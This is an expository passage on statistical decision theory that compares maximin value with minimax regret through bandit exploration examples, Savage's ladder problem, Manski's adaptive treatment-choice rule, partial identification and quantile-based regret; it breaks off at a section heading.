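# Minimax Regret and Maximin Value as Decision Rules for Exploring Agents

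## The two rules, and a choice between a known and an unknown option

Maximin value and minimax regret are two rules for choosing a course of action when the outcome depends on facts that the chooser does not know and has no probabilities for. Both come from statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950. Both rank actions by their worst case, which is the lowest payoff under maximin and, under minimax regret, the widest gap between what the agent got and what it could have got had it known the facts. Maximin can keep an agent that learns only by trying things, such as a doctor with an established therapy and a new one or a program that learns by trial and error, on the option it already knows forever, while minimax regret will usually make it try the alternative.

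### Definitions and names

A policy is a complete plan: it lays down what to do after every possible history of observations, possibly at random. Write μ for an environment, meaning one full specification of the facts that the agent does not know, and U(π, μ) for the expected total payoff of policy π in environment μ. The guaranteed payoff of a policy is the lowest value of U(π, μ) over all the environments that the agent holds possible. The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff:

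maximise, over policies π, the minimum over μ of U(π, μ).

Regret needs one more quantity. Let B(μ) be the highest expected payoff that any policy reaches in μ, which is what an agent who knew μ from the start would earn. That better-informed agent is the comparator. The regret of π in μ is B(μ) − U(π, μ), and the minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise, over policies π, the maximum over μ of [B(μ) − U(π, μ)].

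Writers often describe both rules as games against Nature, an imagined opponent who picks the environment that is worst for the agent. Under maximin, Nature only has to pick an environment with little reward to earn. This doesn't work under minimax regret, because an agent that earns nothing where nothing could be earned has no regret. Nature has to pick an environment with rewards that the agent misses.

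Wald first proposed the worst-case rule in 1939 and developed it fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). His "decision function" is a policy in the sense above. It determines which observations to make, when to stop and what to decide at the end, and it may randomize any of these choices. Each final decision carries a loss, which is never negative and is zero when the decision is correct. The risk is the expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations, and a "minimax solution" is a decision function whose highest risk is as low as possible. Wald thought it a reasonable choice when the experimenter has no prior probabilities to work with. As Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage*, Wald granted that Nature can hardly wish anyone harm, but found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

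The regret rule dates from 1951, when the statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book. Savage defined the loss from an act as the most the agent could have earned in the true state of the world minus what it actually earned. According to Giocoli, Savage presented the rule as Wald's own principle and kept Wald's name for it, but complained that Wald had not distinguished this loss from negative income. He renamed it regret only in 1954, and half-heartedly.

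The literature uses "minimax" for both rules, so a reader has to check whether an author means maximum loss or maximum regret. The confusion does no harm in hypothesis testing and estimation, the problems that statisticians cared about most. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, point out that the best attainable loss in these problems is zero, so maximum risk equals maximum regret. In one of Wald's examples, a buyer must accept or reject a batch of goods with an unknown share of defectives. Accepting causes a loss only if the share is above some threshold, and rejecting only if it is below, with the loss growing with the distance from the threshold. A buyer who knew the share could avoid any loss, so the loss from each choice equals its regret. The two rules differ when the best attainable payoff varies between environments, as it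 does when some worlds are richer than others. Calling the rule for payoffs "maximin" and the rule for shortfalls "minimax regret" keeps them distinct.

### One known arm, one unknown arm

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. A simple case has two arms and T rounds. Arm K gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, and the agent knows this. Arm U gives a constant reward θ between 0 and 1, which the agent does not know but can learn by trying U once.

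After trying arm U once, the agent knows which arm gives the higher reward and does best to take that arm for the rest of the game. Until then it learns nothing, because it already knows the reward from arm K. A policy therefore only has to specify when, if ever, the agent first tries arm U, and this choice can be random.

An agent that never tries arm U collects 0.5T whatever the value of θ. An agent that tries it with probability p has an expected payoff of 0.5T − 0.5p if θ is 0, because the trial gives up one round's payoff from arm K. This worst-case payoff falls as p rises, so maximin requires p = 0. The agent therefore freezes, staying with arm K forever and learning nothing about arm U. Neither the length of the game nor the size of the possible gain changes this. If θ can range from 0.49 to 1,000, a maximin agent still refuses the trial, because in the worst case the trial loses 0.01.

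If the agent never tries arm U, its worst-case regret is 0.5T, which occurs at θ = 1, where it collects 0.5T and could have had T. If it tries arm U in round 1, it has no regret at θ = 1 and a regret of 0.5 at θ = 0. Delaying the trial to round k does not help, because the regret at θ = 0 is still 0.5 and the agent also loses 0.5 in each of the k − 1 earlier rounds if θ = 1. The only policies worth mixing are therefore trying arm U in round 1 and never trying it. Values of θ between 0 and 1 cannot be the worst case for either policy, since the regret shrinks as θ moves towards 0.5.

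Let the agent try arm U in round 1 with probability p, and otherwise never. Its expected regret is then

0.5p at θ = 0, and 0.5T(1 − p) at θ = 1.

A higher p raises the regret at θ = 0 and lowers the regret at θ = 1, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting p = T(1 − p) gives p = T/(T + 1) and a worst regret of 0.5T/(T + 1).

| Rounds T | Probability of a trial in round 1 | Worst regret | Worst regret if the agent always tries | Worst regret if it never tries |
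|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 50 |

In the row for T = 1, the agent has no later round in which to use what a trial reveals, so it tosses a coin between the arms purely to hedge. As T grows, hedging matters less and learning what arm U pays matters more. Compared with a certain trial, randomising lowers the agent's maximum regret by only 0.5/(T + 1), which is 0.005 at T = 100, so an agent that cannot randomise loses almost nothing by trying arm U. The guaranteed payoff is also only slightly lower under minimax regret, at 4.55 for T = 10 compared with 5 under maximin. If arm U pays 1, the minimax-regret agent expects 9.55, while the maximin agent still gets 5.

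The same steps work for any numbers. Suppose the known arm yields c and the unknown arm yields between a and b, where a < c < b. The agent then tries the unknown arm with probability T(b − c)/[T(b − c) + (c − a)], and its worst-case regret approaches c − a, the regret from one bad trial, as the game gets longer. Kirschner, Chandak and colleagues (2024) observe in *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization* that a learner cannot keep its regret at zero while it collects information. But a bad trial adds regret only once, while missing a good arm adds regret in every round. The calculation depends on this difference, so it fails when a trial can be a trap, an action that puts good payoffs permanently out of reach.

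### The priors behind the two rules

θ = 0 is a bad case for both agents, but only one of them avoids arm U. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, explains why.

In one version of the game, Nature chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over environments, and neither Nature nor the agent sees the other's move before choosing. If the agent may also randomise, the expected payoff is linear in the agent's probabilities and in Nature's. The order of moves then makes no difference, so the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee equals the lowest to which Nature can hold an agent who knows the prior and responds optimally. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves this equality for both payoffs and regret, provided that there are finitely many environments, states and actions, the horizon is finite,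 and the agent knows which rewards go with which states and actions. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the regret result to random rewards and, under continuity conditions, to infinite sets of environments.

The least favourable prior is the one with which Nature does best. Wald had already shown that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution relative to this prior, so an agent that believed the prior and maximised its expected payoff could have chosen the same policy. Wald used priors as mathematical tools and did not suppose that anyone held them. Here they show what sort of belief would lead an agent to the same choices as each rule.

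The example is small enough to check by hand. Let q be the probability, under Nature's prior, that arm U pays 1; otherwise it pays 0. With T = 10, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| q | Never try arm U | Try it in round 1 | Know θ from the start | Shortfall of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1/11 | 5 | 5 | 5.45 | 0.45 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 7.25 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

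In the maximin game, Nature chooses a row in which the better of the two policies earns as little as possible. One such row is q = 0, where the agent is certain that arm U yields nothing. The agent stays with arm K because a trial could only confirm what it already believes, so the information would be worthless. Any q up to 1/11 serves Nature equally well. Between 0 and 1/11, a trial has some value, but too little to justify it.

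In the regret game, Nature chooses the prior with the largest value in the last column, which lists the Bayesian regret of the best reply. This is the average regret, under the prior, of an agent that replies optimally to it. It is zero at q = 0 and q = 1, because the agent then knows θ. It peaks at q = 1/(T + 1), which is 1/11 here, with a value of 0.5T/(T + 1). This equals the worst-case regret of the mixed policy. Wald offered such a match as a practical test. If a policy is a best reply to some prior, and its worst-case risk is no higher than its average risk under that prior, then the policy is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

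Under this prior the agent is indifferent between trying arm U and not trying it, so any mixture of the two is a best reply. Only trying U with probability T/(T + 1) also ensures that Nature cannot gain by switching to another prior. If the agent cannot randomise, its lowest worst-case regret is 0.5, but Nature's best prior at T = 10 forces a regret of only 0.455, so the two sides of the theorem are no longer equal.

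The last column also measures how much the agent's expected payoff would rise if it learned the true environment before the first round. A prior with positive Bayesian regret must therefore leave the agent uncertain which policy is best. By the theorem, the least favourable prior has positive Bayesian regret whenever the minimax regret is above zero, so Nature cannot win the regret game with a prior that makes the agent certain of its best policy, though it can in the maximin game. Even a small chance that an arm is good can justify a trial. At T = 100, the least favourable prior for regret gives arm U less than a 1 per cent chance of being the good arm, and a trial still breaks even.

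All this assumes a comparator that knows the environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider a weaker comparator that knows only the prior. In the row q = 1/2, an agent that never tries arm U falls 2.5 short of one that knows θ. Of this shortfall, 0.25 comes from not knowing θ and 2.25 from responding badly to the prior. Only the 2.25 counts as regret against the weaker comparator, so an agent that knows the prior and responds optimally to it has no regret. The theorem then fails, because Nature cannot force any regret if it announces its prior first, yet every fixed policy still has regret under some prior (unless a single policy is best everywhere).

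Minimax regret has a strong tendency to favour exploration, but it can also ignore an informative experiment. Suppose that θ can be 0, 0.6 or 1, and that the agent can buy a test that shows only whether θ is 0.6. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on 0 and 1, which the test cannot tell apart. The test therefore doesn't reduce the worst-case regret, and a minimax-regret agent will pay nothing for it, although an agent who thought 0.6 likely might pay a lot. Savage objected to maximin because it can lead an agent to ignore evidence. In *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, Parmigiani (1992) responds with a case in which minimax regret ignores an experiment and maximin does not. He also shows that, for sequential problems with two final acts, every table with at least three states admits some experiment that the worst-case rule ignores, whether the table lists payoffs or regrets.

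Nature's priors can also be read as the opinions of a group's members. Savage suggested that a worst-case rule suits a group whose members disagree but must act together. If the group includes every prior, then, as Armstrong and colleagues explain, the highest loss any member expects equals the highest loss in any environment, and the rule picks the compromise that minimizes it. A maximin group never tries arm U because one member is sure that it yields nothing. Under minimax regret, that member expects a regret of 0.5 from one trial of arm U, while a member who is sure that it yields 1 expects a regret of 0.5T from never trying it.

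For most realistic problems, nobody can work out the exact policy. Kirschner and colleagues call the direct solution intractable outside "superficially simple problems", because the number of policies that adapt to observations grows exponentially. Algorithms with provable limits on worst-case regret, such as EXP3 for adversarial bandits, give approximate solutions instead.

### Freezing and indifference

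Maximin can also fail to rank policies, a separate fault that critics sometimes confuse with the previous one. Suppose a second unknown arm replaces arm K, so that each of the two arms pays some constant between 0 and 1. In the worst environment both pay 0, so every policy has the same guaranteed payoff and maximin ranks none above another. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a general form of this problem. If Nature may choose any prior, it can choose one under which every reward is zero, and they turn to regret to avoid such "absurd solutions".

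An agent in this position is indifferent between staying and exploring, whereas the agent in the example with arm K has a strict reason to stay, because a trial lowers its guarantee. The indifferent agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. Wald's notion of admissibility breaks some of them by excluding a policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This rules out staying with an arm that has just paid 0, because the other arm cannot pay less. But it allows the policy "stay with the first arm unless it pays exactly 0", because any agent that leaves an arm paying 0.01 to try the other will do worse in the environment where the other pays nothing.

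An agent that starts out indifferent between the arms can still freeze partway through the game. Suppose it picks an arm at random, finds that it pays 0.3, and reapplies maximin to the remaining rounds. That arm is now known, so the argument about arm K applies with 0.3 in place of 0.5, and the agent never tries the other arm. The arm it settles on therefore depends on its random first pick.

Minimax regret distinguishes between these policies. An agent that tries each arm once and then keeps the better one has a regret of at most 1, however long the game is. An agent that picks an arm by coin toss and stays with it regardless of its rewards can have an expected regret as high as 0.5T.

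### When maximin explores

An agent that follows maximin will sometimes explore. Suppose arm K still pays 0.5 a round, and the agent also has two unknown arms. It knows that one of them pays 1 in every round and the other pays 0, but not which is which. If it tosses a coin to choose between them in round 1, its expected payoff for that round is 0.5, the same as from arm K. The result identifies the good arm, which then pays 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. The expected total is T − 0.5 in both environments, compared with 0.5T from arm K, so exploring gives the better guarantee for every T above 1. The guarantees are 1.5 and 1 at T = 2, and 9.5 and 5 at T = 10. No policy guarantees more than T − 0.5, because if the two environments are equally likely, the expected payoff is at most 0.5 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round.

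The even-chance prior is the least favourable one here, and it makes information very valuable. The agent earns 0.5 a round without information and 1 with it. The two rules choose the same policy because the best attainable payoff is T in both environments. Regret is therefore T minus the payoff, so the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff also has the smallest worst-case regret, which is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same coincidence for testing and estimation, where a best loss of zero takes the place of the best payoff of T.

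In general, maximin explores when information raises the guaranteed payoff, that is, when some policy that experiments has a higher worst-case payoff than every policy that does not. By the minimax theorem, this is equivalent to requiring that, under every prior over environments, an agent who knows the prior and acts optimally expects to earn more than it could guarantee without experimenting. The condition fails when there is a single unknown arm that may pay 0, but holds when one of two unknown arms is sure to be good.

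The condition is hard to meet. In the example with a single unknown arm, suppose the agent can observe θ before round 1 without using up a round. If θ = 0, it earns 0.5T whether or not it looks, so looking does not raise its guarantee. Maximin therefore leaves the agent indifferent to information that could double its payoff, and only admissibility gives it a reason to look.

The set of environments matters just as much. In the example with two unknown arms, add a third environment in which both of them pay 0. Any agent that explores now earns less than 0.5T there, while arm K still guarantees 0.5T, so the maximin agent again sticks to arm K, however implausible the third environment is. A minimax-regret agent has much less reason to stop exploring. If it tries the unknown arms in turn until it finds the good one, and returns to arm K if both pay 0, its expected regret is at most 1, against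 0.5T if it never tries them.

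## Treatment choice: a known therapy against an innovation

### Savage's objection to maximin

In his 1951 review of Wald, Savage complained that maximin can make evidence useless. He called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and warned that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would stop an actor from behaving "as though he were in complete ignorance". The economist Manski quotes the passage in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

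*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) gives the example of a man who is about to climb a ladder when he realizes it may be defective. If he throws it away and buys another, he loses 1 unit of utility whether or not the ladder was sound. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. A maximin agent throws the ladder away, because the worst outcome is then a loss of 1 rather than 10.

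Now suppose he has a free test that is wrong one time in ten. If he uses the ladder whenever it passes and the ladder is defective, he loses 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, an expected loss of 1.9. Throwing the ladder away untested guarantees a loss of 1, so he still throws it away, whatever the test result. A more accurate test narrows the gap but can't reverse it. Even a perfect test would only make him indifferent, because he would still lose 1 if the ladder were defective.

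Regret counts only the avoidable part of a loss. If the ladder is defective, using it has a regret of 9 and throwing it away has none. If it is sound, throwing it away has a regret of 2 and using it has none. Without a test, the man minimizes his worst regret by using the ladder with probability 2/11, which keeps it to 1.64. Under minimax regret, the test is worth having and its result changes what he does. Simply obeying it lowers his worst regret to 0.9, and using only about three in four of the ladders that pass lowers it to 0.67.

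Savage proves a more general version. A free observation never raises the minimax regret. If the least favourable prior is unique and gives every state some probability, then any relevant observation lowers it, and as observations accumulate the minimax regret typically falls towards zero. He thought any case for the rule had to rest on this. An observation costs the same whatever is at stake, so in an important decision a fairly cheap observation can make the worst regret small relative to the stakes.

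The condition on the prior matters because, in Parmigiani's cases, where minimax regret ignores an informative experiment, the least favourable prior can give some states no weight. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replies that the two rules still differ. For some decision problems, no experiment has any value to a maximin agent, but it is always possible to devise one that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. Sadler adds that a Bayesian agent also refuses to pay for some relevant experiments. Savage's point therefore seems best stated as the claim that minimax regret can lead an agent to ignore a particular piece of evidence, but not to ignore all evidence.

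Savage never thought the regret rule was correct in general. Someone following it would toss a coin to decide whether to take an even-money bet that American cars would give up the internal combustion engine by 1970, and Savage expected his readers in the 1950s to find that silly. He also conceded that adding an option can change which of the existing options the rule selects. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

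### Dividing the patients

In a medical version of the problem, a planner must treat a large group of patients who look alike, but doesn't have to give them all the same treatment. The standard therapy succeeds in a known share a of cases. The innovation succeeds in a share β, and the planner knows only that β lies between L and U, where L < a < U. The planner can give the innovation to any share s of the patients, chosen at random, and the standard therapy to the rest.

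If β is above a, the regret comes from the patients who stayed on the standard therapy, and it equals (β − a)(1 − s). If β is below a, it comes from those who got the innovation, and it equals (a − β)s. The worst cases are therefore β = U, with regret (U − a)(1 − s), and β = L, with regret (a − L)s. As in the bandit example, the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

s = (U − a)/(U − L).

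*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) derives this share and recommends it for policy in general. The formula for the share is the one-round case of the earlier bandit formula, with a share of patients in place of a probability. At this share, the worst-case regret is (U − a)(a − L)/(U − L).

With a standard therapy that succeeds in 60 per cent of cases, the formula gives these results:

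| Possible success rates of the innovation | Share under minimax regret | Worst regret | Share under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the innovation is certain to be better, so the formula no longer applies and both rules give it to everyone. In the other rows maximin gives it to nobody, because the guaranteed success rate, 0.6 − (0.6 − L)s, falls with every patient who switches. A maximin planner who starts in the first row would adopt the innovation on reaching the third, but can't get there unless someone else runs a trial. As long as nobody receives the innovation, no outcomes come in and the interval stays at 0.3 to 0.9.

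By hedging, the minimax-regret planner accepts a lower guaranteed success rate. In the first row, half the patients get a therapy that might succeed only 30 per cent of the time, so the guaranteed rate falls from 0.60 to 0.45, but the overall rate may be as high as 0.75.

Manski argues that wide intervals of this kind are common even after good research, because studies are short, draw on volunteers and lose subjects. One of his examples is the Perry Preschool Project, a randomised experiment in which 67 per cent of the children who attended preschool later graduated from high school, against 49 per cent of the others. A planner might want to predict the graduation rate if preschool were offered but not required. Without assumptions about which parents would accept or how their children would respond, the planner can conclude from the experiment only that the rate would lie between 16 and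 100 per cent. The formula needs L and U as inputs, so the planner must also know how badly the evidence could mislead.

Splitting the patients is sometimes the cautious choice too. Manski imagines a fatal disease, "x-pox", with two treatments. Only one works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole community or nobody, while an even split saves half. The even split is optimal under both maximin and minimax regret, because the best attainable result is again the same in both states.

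### A trial that nobody designed

Manski's adaptive minimax-regret rule applies the formula again to each new group of patients, using the bounds the evidence then supports. The planner solves a one-period problem each time and does not plan across periods. Manski presents this as a merit, since no group has to make a sacrifice for later ones. But because the planner assigns patients at random, every split between 0 and 1 is also a randomised experiment, and its results narrow the bounds for the next group.

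In his worked example, the innovation is a summer programme before high school, and the outcome is the number of grades a student completes in the following four years. The average under the existing curriculum is 2.7. Nothing is known about the programme at first, so its average could be anything from 0 to 4, and the share of students assigned to it is (4 − 2.7)/4, or 0.325. After a year, 90 per cent of the participants have completed their first grade, which puts the programme's average between 0.9 and 3.9 and raises the share to 0.4. Later results raise it to 0.5, then 0.7 and finally 1, when the programme's average is known to be 3.1. A district using maximin would have kept every student in the existing curriculum, with its average of 2.7.

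The same thing happens with the therapy. Half the first group gets the innovation. If their outcomes rule out success rates below 0.5, three quarters of the next group get it, and if later outcomes rule out rates below 0.7, everyone does. If the outcomes instead rule out rates above 0.5, the share drops to zero. The planner never puts a value on information, and would split the first group the same way even if no patients were to follow.

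A rule that ignores the future experiments about as well as one that plans for it, because the planner can divide the group. In a very large group, giving the innovation to any positive share of patients reveals its success rate. Later groups therefore gain equally from every such share, and the best choice depends only on the present group's regret. A minimax-regret planner who looked ahead would pick the same split. The bandit agent could not divide a round between two arms, which is why its probability of a trial rose towards 1 as the game got longer. The argument for ignoring the future is weaker for a rare disease with a few dozen patients, because each extra patient on the innovation adds noticeably to what the planner learns.

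Manski compares his adaptive rule with the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires before it approves a drug. These trials typically give the new drug to two or three thousand people, out of a patient population that may number in the hundreds of thousands or millions. The subjects are volunteers, whereas the adaptive rule draws at random from everyone who needs treatment. Trials are also often too short to observe the outcome that matters, so researchers measure a substitute, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks. The adaptive rule uses the real outcome, however long it takes to observe.

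The difference in size has large consequences for patients. Suppose the interval is 0.3 to 0.9 and 3,000 people in a group of 100,000 get the drug in a trial while the rest wait. If the drug is as bad as it could be, 900 successful treatments are lost. If it is as good as it could be, 29,100 are lost among the 97,000 who wait. An even split loses 15,000 in either case. The minimax-regret choice is the even split because its largest possible loss is smaller, and the rule gives equal weight to successes lost through a bad drug and through waiting. Manski sees no reason in principle to weigh the two errors differently. Regulators evidently do, and a planner who agrees with them will want a smaller share of patients to get the drug than the formula implies.

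Three thousand patients are enough to estimate a success rate to within about two percentage points. The other 47,000 add little, so learning does not justify the larger share either. If outcomes were visible within weeks, it would be better to run a small trial first and then treat everyone based on the results. The formula makes most sense when outcomes take years to appear and patients need treatment in the meantime.

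Regulators also use the data differently. The FDA's procedure keeps the standard therapy unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new drug is no better. Suppose the standard therapy works half the time and ten patients try the new one. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires at least nine successes. If the new drug's true success rate is 0.77, it will fail this test about 71 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.19. A planner who adopts the drug after six or more successes, and tosses a coin at five, never has an expected loss above 0.03. For trials of this kind, with the standard rate known and the new one anywhere from 0 to 1, Manski reports that the minimax-regret rule comes close to adopting whichever therapy has the higher observed success rate, as this planner does.

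The maximin rule is never to adopt the innovation, whatever the trial results. When the innovation is the worse therapy, any rule that sometimes adopts it will sometimes do so after a lucky run, so its expected success rate is below a, whereas never adopting guarantees a.

Some problems don't allow splitting. It gives different treatments to patients who look identical, so they are treated equally only in the sense that each had the same chance of receiving each treatment. Manski points out that societies accept this in jury service, random tax audits and clinical trials, but they may refuse it elsewhere. Sometimes the consequences can't be divided either. Countries could try different carbon policies on different firms, but every policy would affect the same climate.

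### When data cannot settle the question

In the problems discussed so far, enough data would always reveal the better therapy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026, accepted at the *Review of Economic Studies*) considers problems in which even unlimited data may not reveal the better option. Its main example is a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. Each of those countries supplies an estimate of the policy's effect, with a normally distributed error of known variance. The effect at home can differ from the effect in another country by at most a constant times the distance between the two countries' characteristics. If that limit is 18.75 for the most similar country and the true effect there is 10, the effect at home could be anything from −8.75 to 28.75. Economists call this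 partial identification. As before, the government may adopt the policy for a share of the population, and welfare is the average of what the two options yield, weighted by the share of people under each.

By the theorem on maximin, keeping the status quo is optimal regardless of the data if two conditions hold. First, the new policy is no better than the status quo in at least one possible state. Second, the status quo's lowest welfare over all states equals its lowest welfare over the states where the new policy is no better. In those states, no rule can do better than the status quo. So no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest welfare in those states, and by the second condition the status quo guarantees that much.

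This argument doesn't depend on normal errors or partial identification, so it also covers the ordinary drug trial. If the welfare from the status quo is known, the second condition holds automatically. The condition fails when the status quo is at its worst in a state where the innovation would help. Suppose the standard drug cures 60 per cent of patients infected with one strain of a disease and 20 per cent of those infected with another, while the new drug cures 30 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second. A planner who doesn't know which strain is spreading can guarantee a cure rate of at most 47 per cent, by splitting the patients between the drugs. A perfect test for the strain would raise the guarantee to 60 per cent, so a maximin planner would pay for it. If both options are unknown and either could be arbitrarily bad, Montiel Olea and colleagues note that typically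 every rule is maximin, the same indifference that arose with two unknown arms.

Admissibility could break some of these ties in the bandit examples, but it can't here. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification with normal errors, every rule is admissible, even one that adopts the policy only when the estimates look bad. To see why, suppose that one rule did at least as well as another in every state. Take true effects abroad that leave open whether the effect at home is positive or negative. The first rule must adopt the policy at least as often on average as the second if the effect at home is positive, and at most as often if it is negative. So the two rules adopt equally often on average, and this holds for a whole range of true effects abroad. With normal errors, that is possible only if the rules make the same choice for almost all data.

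The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Montiel Olea and colleagues give a case with errors no larger than 1 in size, where tossing a coin regardless of the data is plainly worse than following the estimate when it is far from zero. But when effects are fully identified and errors are normal, only rules of the form "adopt if the estimate exceeds some cutoff" pass this filter, so losing it is a real drawback of partial identification.

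Minimax regret still uses the data, though it may not give a unique answer. Here Montiel Olea and colleagues also assume symmetry and linearity, so that every possible state has a mirror image with the opposite effects. In the example, if the allowance for differences between the home country and its nearest neighbour is below about 1.25 times the standard error of the neighbour's estimate, the only optimal rule is to adopt when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive. Above that threshold, infinitely many rules are optimal, and none of them uses a simple cutoff.

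With numbers from an earlier empirical study, the allowance is 18.75 and the standard error is 3.9, so the allowance is far above that point. One optimal rule raises the share of the population given the policy in a straight line, from zero when the neighbour's estimate is about −18.75 to one when it is about 18.75. Another follows a smooth S-shaped curve that never quite reaches zero or one. At an estimate of 10, the first rule gives the policy to 77 per cent of the population and the second to 76 per cent. At an estimate of 19, the first gives it to everyone and the second to 91 per cent. Both rules have the same worst-case regret, so the criterion does not determine which to use.

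Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the straight-line rule because, they argue, governments dislike treating similar people differently. Within a broad class of symmetric rules that depend on the same weighted sum of estimates, it divides the population over the narrowest range of data. It also divides people only when the estimated bounds on the effect at home include both positive and negative values. If the neighbour's true effect were known, Manski's share would be the only optimal choice, and at an estimate of 10 the straight-line rule gives nearly the same share.

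In their model the government decides once, so it splits the population purely as a hedge. But if it gives the policy to part of its own population, it also obtains data on how the policy works there, which no study abroad could supply. Mathematically, the share could also be the probability of adopting the policy for the whole country. That hedges equally well in expectation, but if the draw favours the status quo, the government learns nothing. So Manski's argument about learning requires actually dividing the population, even though the regret calculation does not.

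### A planner who cares about a quantile

So far, the planner's regret has been based on an average, such as the share of patients who recover. Some planners care more about another point in the distribution, such as median survival or the earnings of the poorest tenth. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023, revised January 2026) replaces the average with a quantile. The α-quantile is, roughly, the outcome that a share α of people do not exceed, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the planner sees a finite sample of patients before choosing a treatment.

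When the sample includes patients on both treatments, every rule has a worst-case regret of 1, the highest possible value, except in the extreme case α = 1, where only the best possible outcome counts. Outside that case, every rule is therefore minimax-regret optimal, including rules that ignore the data.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let an outcome be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so that the median is 1 when more than half recover and 0 when fewer than half do. Suppose that ten patients have tried each treatment, and that the planner picks the one with more recoveries, or the innovation if there is a tie. Suppose also that the innovation never works and the standard therapy works 50.04 per cent of the time. The planner then picks the innovation only if all ten patients on the standard therapy fail to recover, which happens less than once in a thousand samples.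 Over repeated use of the rule, these rare mistakes lower the overall recovery rate to 49.99 per cent. The median outcome is then 0, when the standard therapy would have given a median of 1, so the regret is 1 even though the average recovery rate has fallen by only about 0.05 percentage points.

More data would not help the planner, because any finite sample leaves some chance of a mistake, and Nature can put the better treatment so close to the threshold that this chance is enough to cross it. Breaking ties in favour of the standard therapy would not help either, because Nature would then swap the two treatments.

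In Manski's problem, regret is proportional to the share of patients on the wrong treatment, so a planner can balance one error against the other and can reduce both by learning. This proportionality fails when the planner evaluates outcomes by a quantile, because a quantile can jump from one end of the scale to the other after an arbitrarily small change in the distribution. Neither hedging nor learning then lowers the worst-case regret, because only eliminating error completely would lower it.

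If the standard therapy's quantile, q, is known and the sample covers only the innovation, minimax regret gives definite advice, but the advice still doesn't depend on the data. Never using the innovation has a worst regret of 1 − q, which occurs if the innovation's quantile is 1. When q is above one half, any rule that might use the innovation has a worst regret of at least q, because the standard therapy may again be on the edge. So if q exceeds one half, at 0.6 for example, minimax regret requires the planner never to use the innovation, whatever the trial shows, just as maximin would. If q is below one half, always using the innovation is optimal, and if q is exactly one half, every rule is optimal.

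How much this matters to a real planner depends on whether such finely balanced cases should be counted as possible. Restricting outcomes to success and failure does not rule these cases out, nor does requiring continuous distributions. Guggenberger and colleagues also simulated trials with 30 patients over a grid of 18,564 distributions for the innovation, which did not include the finely balanced cases. On this grid, for the 0.9-quantile and with the standard therapy's outcomes spread smoothly, a rule that followed the trial data had lower maximum regret than the rules that ignored the data.

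The definition of regret matters too. Guggenberger and colleagues take the quantile over all the randomness at once, including which sample the planner draws. One could instead compute the quantile separately for each sample and then average, which would give a mistake that happens once in a thousand samples only a thousandth of the weight. They don't rule this out, but they find their own definition natural for someone choosing a single treatment for a single person. For a planner with data on both treatments, they suggest using a rule that is minimax-regret optimal for the average outcome, because it uses the data and is no worse than any other rule by the quantile criterion.

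## Learning from data whose quality is unknown

The planners in the previous cases knew how noisy their data were. Someone reading a hundred product reviews may not know this, because the reviewers may have tested the product carefully or never opened the box. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, work out what such an agent should believe. An agent using maximin learns nothing from the data, while one using minimax regret learns more slowly than an agent who knows how good the data are.

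In their basic model, a question has the answer yes or no, and both are equally likely at the start. The agent sees n signals, each pointing to yes or no. Each signal independently matches the true answer with probability π, its precision. The agent knows only that this precision is the same for every signal and lies between ½, where signals are coin tosses, and 1, where they are always right. The agent then reports a probability for yes, and its loss is the squared difference between the report and the truth, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

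The squared loss represents the combined loss from many later decisions. Suppose the agent will face bets that are each worth taking only if the probability of yes exceeds some threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the agent assigns yes a probability of 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.8, it makes mistakes only on bets with thresholds between the two. Doubling the gap doubles both the number of mistakes and the average loss per mistake, so the total loss grows with the square of the gap.

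### Why a maximin agent reports its prior

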